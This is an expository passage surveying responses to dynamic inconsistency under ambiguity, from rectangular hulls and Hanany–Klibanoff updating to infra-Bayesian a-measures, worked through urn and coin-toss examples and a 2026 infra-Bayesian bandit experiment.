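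Bastianello and colleagues defend the hull as a precaution. They treat each distribution as the opinion of one expert on a panel that advises a government. The government follows the experts when they all agree, and otherwise chooses by the most pessimistic opinion. To avoid decisions it will later regret, it enlarges the panel by combining one expert's probabilities for the possible announcements with forecasts after each announcement from any of the others. Coherence requires the new panel to keep the old one's unanimous judgements about how likely each announcement is and about what to prefer after it. Prudence requires that the new panel not agree on anything the old panel disputed. The largest panel that meets both conditions is the rectangular hull.

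But the original panel also meets both conditions, because it trivially agrees with itself. To single out the hull, Bastianello and colleagues also require adding as many experts as possible, and they justify this requirement by the inconsistency that would otherwise remain. Their result explains well what the hull preserves, but it gives little independent reason to enlarge the set. They also quote Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who would instead require dynamic consistency only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect.

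### Whose tree?

In *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, Hill (2020) argues that the conflict arises because theorists apply dynamic consistency to their own decision tree rather than the one the agent has in mind. Suppose the agent thinks she might hear "green", "not green" or nothing. She would prefer red after "not green" and blue after hearing nothing. If she has to choose one colour for both cases, either choice agrees with one of her later preferences, so she can prefer blue beforehand without being inconsistent.

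Hill gives a numerical example with the same structure as the urn. In terms of the urn, the agent hears nothing with probability 2/3 and hears "green" with a probability between 1/12 and 1/6. Beforehand, blue guarantees 19/36 and red guarantees 7/18, and dynamic consistency holds. But even here, the chance of red is no longer known and can lie anywhere between 5/18 and 17/36.

Hill also proves that if a dynamically consistent agent expects to hear exactly one of "green" and "not green", her set of probabilities must be rectangular. If the set isn't rectangular, he advises the analyst to check whether she really expects to hear one of those two reports. Hill considers this a better justification for rectangular sets than the earlier ones, which he says are often thought "partial at best, and ad hoc at worst".

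Hill's argument is less convincing when someone has told the agent exactly what the announcement will be. To remain consistent, she must then give up her estimate of 1/3 for red. Hill accepts that agreeing to receive information can change an agent's beliefs before any arrives, and compares this to insurance, where the probability of damage may depend on the policy an owner buys. But an insured owner may take less care, whereas agreeing to hear an announcement has no effect on a ball already drawn.

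The refusal of free information can also return. Hill shows that for a dynamically consistent agent, an offer of information has non-negative value in every choice problem exactly when the set she would hold after accepting it lies inside the set she would hold after declining. The hull is larger than the original set, so an agent who would adopt it if she agreed to listen would decline and keep the 2/3 that blue guarantees. Hill considers such refusals reasonable because, in his view, they occur only when listening would mean losing other information she expected to have.

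### What recursion implies for attitudes to ambiguity

Rectangularity applies to the maxmin rule, but calculating values backwards affects other rules too. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) study agents who receive consumption in every period. They assume that values are recursive and that an agent prefers a plan if it gives her a better stream of consumption in every state of the world. They prove that her aversion to ambiguity must then be constant, meaning that making her better off by a sure amount never changes how she ranks an uncertain option against a certain one.

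Their proof yields a condition that they call generalized rectangularity:

I₀(ξ) = β · I₁( I₀(ξ¹) / β )

Here ξ is an uncertain lifetime utility, and I₀(ξ) is the sure amount the agent considers equally good. I₁ gives the equivalent sure amount for uncertainty that the next period will resolve, and ξ¹ lists what ξ becomes after each possible next observation. For a maxmin agent, the condition reduces to Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity.

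A maxmin agent automatically satisfies constant aversion, because adding a sure amount to an option raises its lower expectation by exactly that amount. But the condition matters to anyone who hopes to avoid the maxmin rule's problems by adopting a more flexible rule. Experiments by Baillon and Placido suggest that people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off. Marinacci and colleagues show that a model cannot combine this pattern with recursive values and a single initial valuation of lifetime utility. They give up the initial valuation and propose a weaker condition, which requires a preference between two plans only when one is better in every state and every period.

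They find that recursion places no general restriction on attitudes to ambiguity when the only payoff comes at the end, as in the urn. It can still restrict particular models. Savochkin and colleagues studied the smooth ambiguity model, in which an agent averages over distributions with a penalty for spread instead of taking the minimum. They found that if ambiguity is present both before and after the announcement, she can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism only if her aversion to ambiguity is constant.

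## Counting the outcomes that did not occur: the infra-Bayesian rule

The third response is to give up consequentialism and keep counting what the agent's plan would have yielded in outcomes that have been ruled out. Infra-Bayesianism uses this approach, but economists had developed most of the idea earlier.

### Holding the rest of the plan fixed

An expected utility maximizer can work out her preferences after an event E from her current ones. To compare two options given E, she supposes that both pay the same amount h if E doesn't happen, and asks which she currently prefers. By the sure-thing principle, her answer doesn't depend on h. A maxmin agent's answer does, so each h gives a different updating rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler studied this family of rules in 1993, and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) summarizes their work.

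Let V(f, h) be the lower expectation, under the original credal set, of an option that yields f if E happens and h if it doesn't. After E happens, an agent using the rule for h ranks each option f by V(f, h).

Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting h to the best possible prize. The agent then treats E as a disappointment, which they thought suited a pessimist. In the urn example, this rule favours blue, as maximum likelihood updating does. The two rules agree for every agent whose preferences also fit a model with a single non-additive probability.

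Like maximum likelihood updating, the rule breaks the plan to bet on red in the version where green pays 0. Because h is the same in every problem, the updated ranking depends only on payoffs within E. As Pires notes, Gilboa and Schmeidler required this of any updating rule, so they had not yet given up consequentialism.

The agent keeps her plans in both versions only if she sets h to what her plan pays outside E, which is 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. Machina and Schmeidler proposed a rule of this form in 1992.

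### Conditioning only some of the distributions

Hanany and Klibanoff wanted the agent to go on using the maxmin rule with an ordinary credal set after the observation. Their solution is to condition only some of the distributions. She first finds those under which her planned action is best after E, among the available options that pay the same as her plan outside E. She notes the lowest conditional value that any of them gives her plan. She then conditions every distribution in the original set that gives the plan at least this value, and drops the others. (This is the most inclusive of their rules. The others keep fewer distributions.)

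In the urn example, betting on blue is best after "not green" if there are at least as many blue balls as red ones, so the agent keeps the distributions with t ≤ 1/3. Blue then has a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, and she bets on blue as planned. If green pays 0, she planned to bet on red, so she keeps the distributions with t ≥ 1/3 and carries out that plan too.

The method works for any credal set and any event that has positive probability under every distribution in the set. If the set is rectangular for the observation, the most inclusive rule agrees with prior-by-prior updating.

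The drawback is that her beliefs after the news depend on what she could have chosen. Hanany and Klibanoff illustrate this by adding a third option, which pays 19/36 whether the ball is red or blue. With their narrower range for the unknown colours, she must then give red a probability of at least 19/36 after learning "not green" if green pays 0, and at most 17/36 if green pays 1. They prove that any dynamically consistent rule that leaves her with a credal set must in general depend on the available options, as well as on the event and the plan.

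Their rules also ensure only that the planned action remains among the best. Before the news, the blue plan guaranteed 2/3 and the coin toss 1/2. Under the most inclusive rule, both guarantee 1/2 afterwards, so the agent is still willing to follow the blue plan but no longer prefers it. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule that leaves her with a credal set can always keep strict preferences strict, or always preserve her whole ranking of the options that match her plan outside E.

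The urn shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose an option pays r on red, s on blue and k on green. Its expected value beforehand is

r/3 + (2/3 − t) · s + t · k

The worst t depends on whether blue pays more or less than green, but for a credal set over red and blue alone, the worst case depends on whether blue pays more or less than red. So to reproduce her original ranking, the agent needs a record of what green would have paid.

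### From two environments to a-measures

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of learning for agents that cannot describe the world exactly, because it is too complex and contains the agent. Each hypothesis is a set of possibilities that share some property, such as "every other bit is 0". The agent should eventually do at least as well as it could guarantee if it knew which of these properties hold. Kosoy and Appel wanted a new updating rule because conditioning each possibility separately makes such an agent dynamically inconsistent.

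They use two environments to illustrate the problem. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, she earns 1 if she names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, she earns 0.5 if the coin landed tails, whatever she says. If it landed heads, she earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". She doesn't know which environment she is in and assigns no probabilities to the two.

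After tails, she should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The two remaining policies differ only in what she says after heads.

| | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beforehand: always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Beforehand: match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After heads, prior by prior: say "tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After heads, prior by prior: say "heads" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

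She plans always to say "tails". But after she sees heads and conditions on it, the two answers tie at 0, so she no longer has a reason to follow the plan. (Appel and Kosoy leave out randomized policies, since a source of randomness may be biased or visible to the environment. An agent with a reliable one could guarantee 0.625 by saying "heads" a quarter of the time after heads.)

The missing information is what she would have earned after tails, which contributes 0.5 to her expected value in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" after heads adds 0 and 0.5, for totals of 0.5 and 0.75. Saying "heads" adds 0.5 and 0, for totals of 1 and 0.25. These totals are the original figures, so "tails" is again the better answer.

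For each distribution, then, she has to keep a measure m and a number b. The measure m gives the outcomes still possible their original probabilities, without scaling them up to add to 1. Scaling each distribution separately would erase the difference between one that gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and one that gave it 0.01. The number b is the amount that the excluded outcomes contributed to her plan's expected value. The pair (m, b) is called an a-measure, short for affine measure, and it gives an option f the value m(f) + b.

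An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of such pairs, and the agent values an option by the lowest value that any pair gives it. Appel and Kosoy scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and require that a constant payoff of 0 have value 0 and a constant payoff of 1 have value 1. They also add every pair that would never lower the minimum, including some whose measures have negative parts, so that two different infradistributions always assign different values to some option. Before these pairs are added, a credal set corresponds to the case where every m adds up to 1 and every b is 0.

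The same object can also be described as a function that assigns each option a value. The function must be concave, so a mixture of two options is worth at least the average of their values. It must also never fall when payoffs rise and meet a continuity condition. A single probability distribution is the case where the function is linear.

### The update

Let h be what the agent's plan pays outside E. To update on E, she changes each a-measure in three steps:

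1. She restricts m to the outcomes in E.
2. She adds to b the expected value, under the old m, of the payoffs h outside E.
3. She renormalizes, by subtracting one constant from every b and dividing every m and b by another, so that paying 0 throughout E is again worth 0 and paying 1 throughout E is worth 1.

In terms of values, where V is now the agent's valuation before the update, the result is

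value of f after E = [ V(f, h) − V(0, h) ] / [ V(1, h) − V(0, h) ]

Only V(f, h) depends on f, so after E she ranks her options exactly as she ranked the complete plans that contain them, which makes her dynamically consistent. Gilboa and Schmeidler used the same comparison, with h taken from the plan. The update fails if the denominator is 0, which happens when her worst case is the same whatever she does after E.

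For a single distribution, the payoffs outside E cancel and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

Setting h to 1 gives another familiar rule. For an event A inside E, the formula becomes

[ lower P(A or not E) − lower P(not E) ] / [ 1 − lower P(not E) ]

This is Dempster's rule of conditioning. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed it in the 1960s, and it became part of the theory of belief functions.

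An agent may also have several infradistributions as hypotheses, with a prior weight wᵢ on each. Appel and Kosoy prove that updating the mixture is the same as updating each hypothesis and giving it a new weight proportional to

wᵢ · [ Vᵢ(1, h) − Vᵢ(0, h) ]

For an ordinary distribution, the term in brackets is the probability of E, so this is Bayes' rule for hypotheses. In general, the term measures how much the agent's payoff after E can improve her worst case. For the urn set and the event "not green", it is 1 if green pays 1 and 1/3 if green pays 0. If nothing the agent does after E can improve her worst case under a hypothesis, that hypothesis gets a weight of 0 and no longer affects her choices.

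### The urn and the two tosses

If green pays 1, updating on "not green" turns each distribution in the urn set into an a-measure with weight 1/3 on red, weight 2/3 − t on blue, and b = t. The weight on blue and b add up to 2/3, so a bet on blue is worth 2/3 whatever t is. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + t, which guarantees 1/3, and the coin toss guarantees 1/2. These guarantees are the same as before the update, so the agent bets on blue, as planned. If green pays 0, b is 0, and before renormalizing, red guarantees 1/3 and blue guarantees 0, so she bets on red, also as planned. Unlike the rectangular hull, the rule preserves both of her original plans.

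In the two-toss example, the agent can bet on a second head or take a sure 0.4. Suppose she plans to bet after either result, and the first toss lands heads. If p is again the probability of two heads, the bet contributes p and the bet she would have made after tails contributes 1/2 − p, so the total is 0.5 for every p. Taking the 0.4 contributes only 0.2, because heads had probability 1/2, and the total of 0.2 + 1/2 − p can be as low as 0.2. So she bets, and by the same calculation she also bets after tails. Since seeing the toss no longer changes what she does, she has no reason to pay to avoid it.

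After renormalizing, the bet is worth 1 and the sure payment 0.4, whichever way the first toss landed, but these values are not estimates of the coin's behaviour. If someone unexpectedly offered her 0.9 in place of the bet after heads, she would refuse, because 0.9 would contribute 0.45 to her total and guarantee her no more than that. She keeps the bet as a hedge because it wins in exactly the cases where the bet after tails would have lost, even though the first toss has already landed heads and she will never make that other bet.

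### What the update needs

To update by the infra-Bayesian rule, an agent needs her utility function and her plan for the outcomes that did not occur, whereas prior-by-prior updating lets her revise her beliefs before she knows what decisions she will use them for. She also has to find the best plan at the start, because following the rule does not guarantee that she will find it later. If she had planned to take the 0.4 whether the coin landed heads or tails, then after heads, taking it would guarantee 0.4 in total and switching to the bet would guarantee only 0.2, so she would stick to the inferior plan.

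The result is also usually no longer a credal set. Suppose green pays 1/2 in the urn example. After updating on "not green" and renormalizing, a bet that pays 1 on blue and a bet that pays 1/2 on blue are both worth 1/2. Both had a lower expectation of 1/3 before the update, because the larger bet's worst case is an urn with many green balls and few blue ones, while the smaller bet pays the same on either colour. No credal set can give both bets the same value of 1/2, because halving all of a bet's payoffs would halve its lower expectation.

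The first two steps of the update are linear, so they create no new corner points in the set. A program that starts with a finite number of corner points can therefore update only those.

### Why should the earlier plan decide?

One reader of Appel and Kosoy's work objected that the agent's earlier self has no special authority, and changed the example to sharpen the point. If saying "heads" after heads earns 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0, then before the flip, matching the coin guarantees 0.3, still less than the 0.5 from always saying "tails". Once she has seen heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, but the rule still has her say "tails".

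Kosoy replied that the same complaint applies to Bayesianism, since priors are subjective and one could ask why later beliefs should follow from them. It is still worth asking which rule an earlier self would impose if it could. Theorists also state their guarantees for learning algorithms from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet those guarantees should stay consistent with the prior. Kosoy accepts that an agent sometimes has reason to trust its later reasoning over its earlier reasoning, for example after running new computations.

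This is a good answer for someone designing an algorithm. The comparison with Bayesianism is less convincing, because a Bayesian never has to choose between the plan they made before updating and the preferences they hold afterwards.

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in AI alignment, doubted that dynamic consistency matters as much for an agent with limited abilities. The strongest arguments for it describe an agent who loses money by returning to a situation much like the one she started in. Armstrong was interested in agents who discover something that changes their whole model of the world, a change they can't easily reverse. Kosoy answered that limited agents can be dynamically consistent too, and saw no reason to weaken the requirement when the theory already meets it. But Kosoy expected practical algorithms to use simplified updates.

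### Was the new rule needed?

In 2020, Appel and Kosoy presented the extra term and the dynamically consistent update as one of their main innovations, though Hanany and Klibanoff had published dynamically consistent rules for maxmin agents in 2007. Kosoy later credited the correct update to Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper, which expresses it through preferences instead of a-measures. Kosoy also said the main novelty was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory. The credit to the 1993 paper is fair for the form of the rule, but Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured a version that fixes h at the best prize.

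Kosoy also doubted that the theory had needed the new rule to obtain its guarantees, and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. Brittany Gelb's 2025 introduction to the theory fits this view. For simplicity, it defines optimal policies and learning with credal sets alone. It evaluates whole policies from the start, so it does not need a rule for updating sets.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms without knowing which was better. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent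 did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worst case, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite probability of being in one.

Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability of a risky world. A Bayesian agent that started with a probability of 1% had a median regret of 609.6. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct probability.

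These differences reflect both the benefits and the drawbacks of preparing for the worst. Aryal and colleagues did not test a maxmin agent that conditions every distribution, so their results do not show whether the new update improves on prior-by-prior updating.
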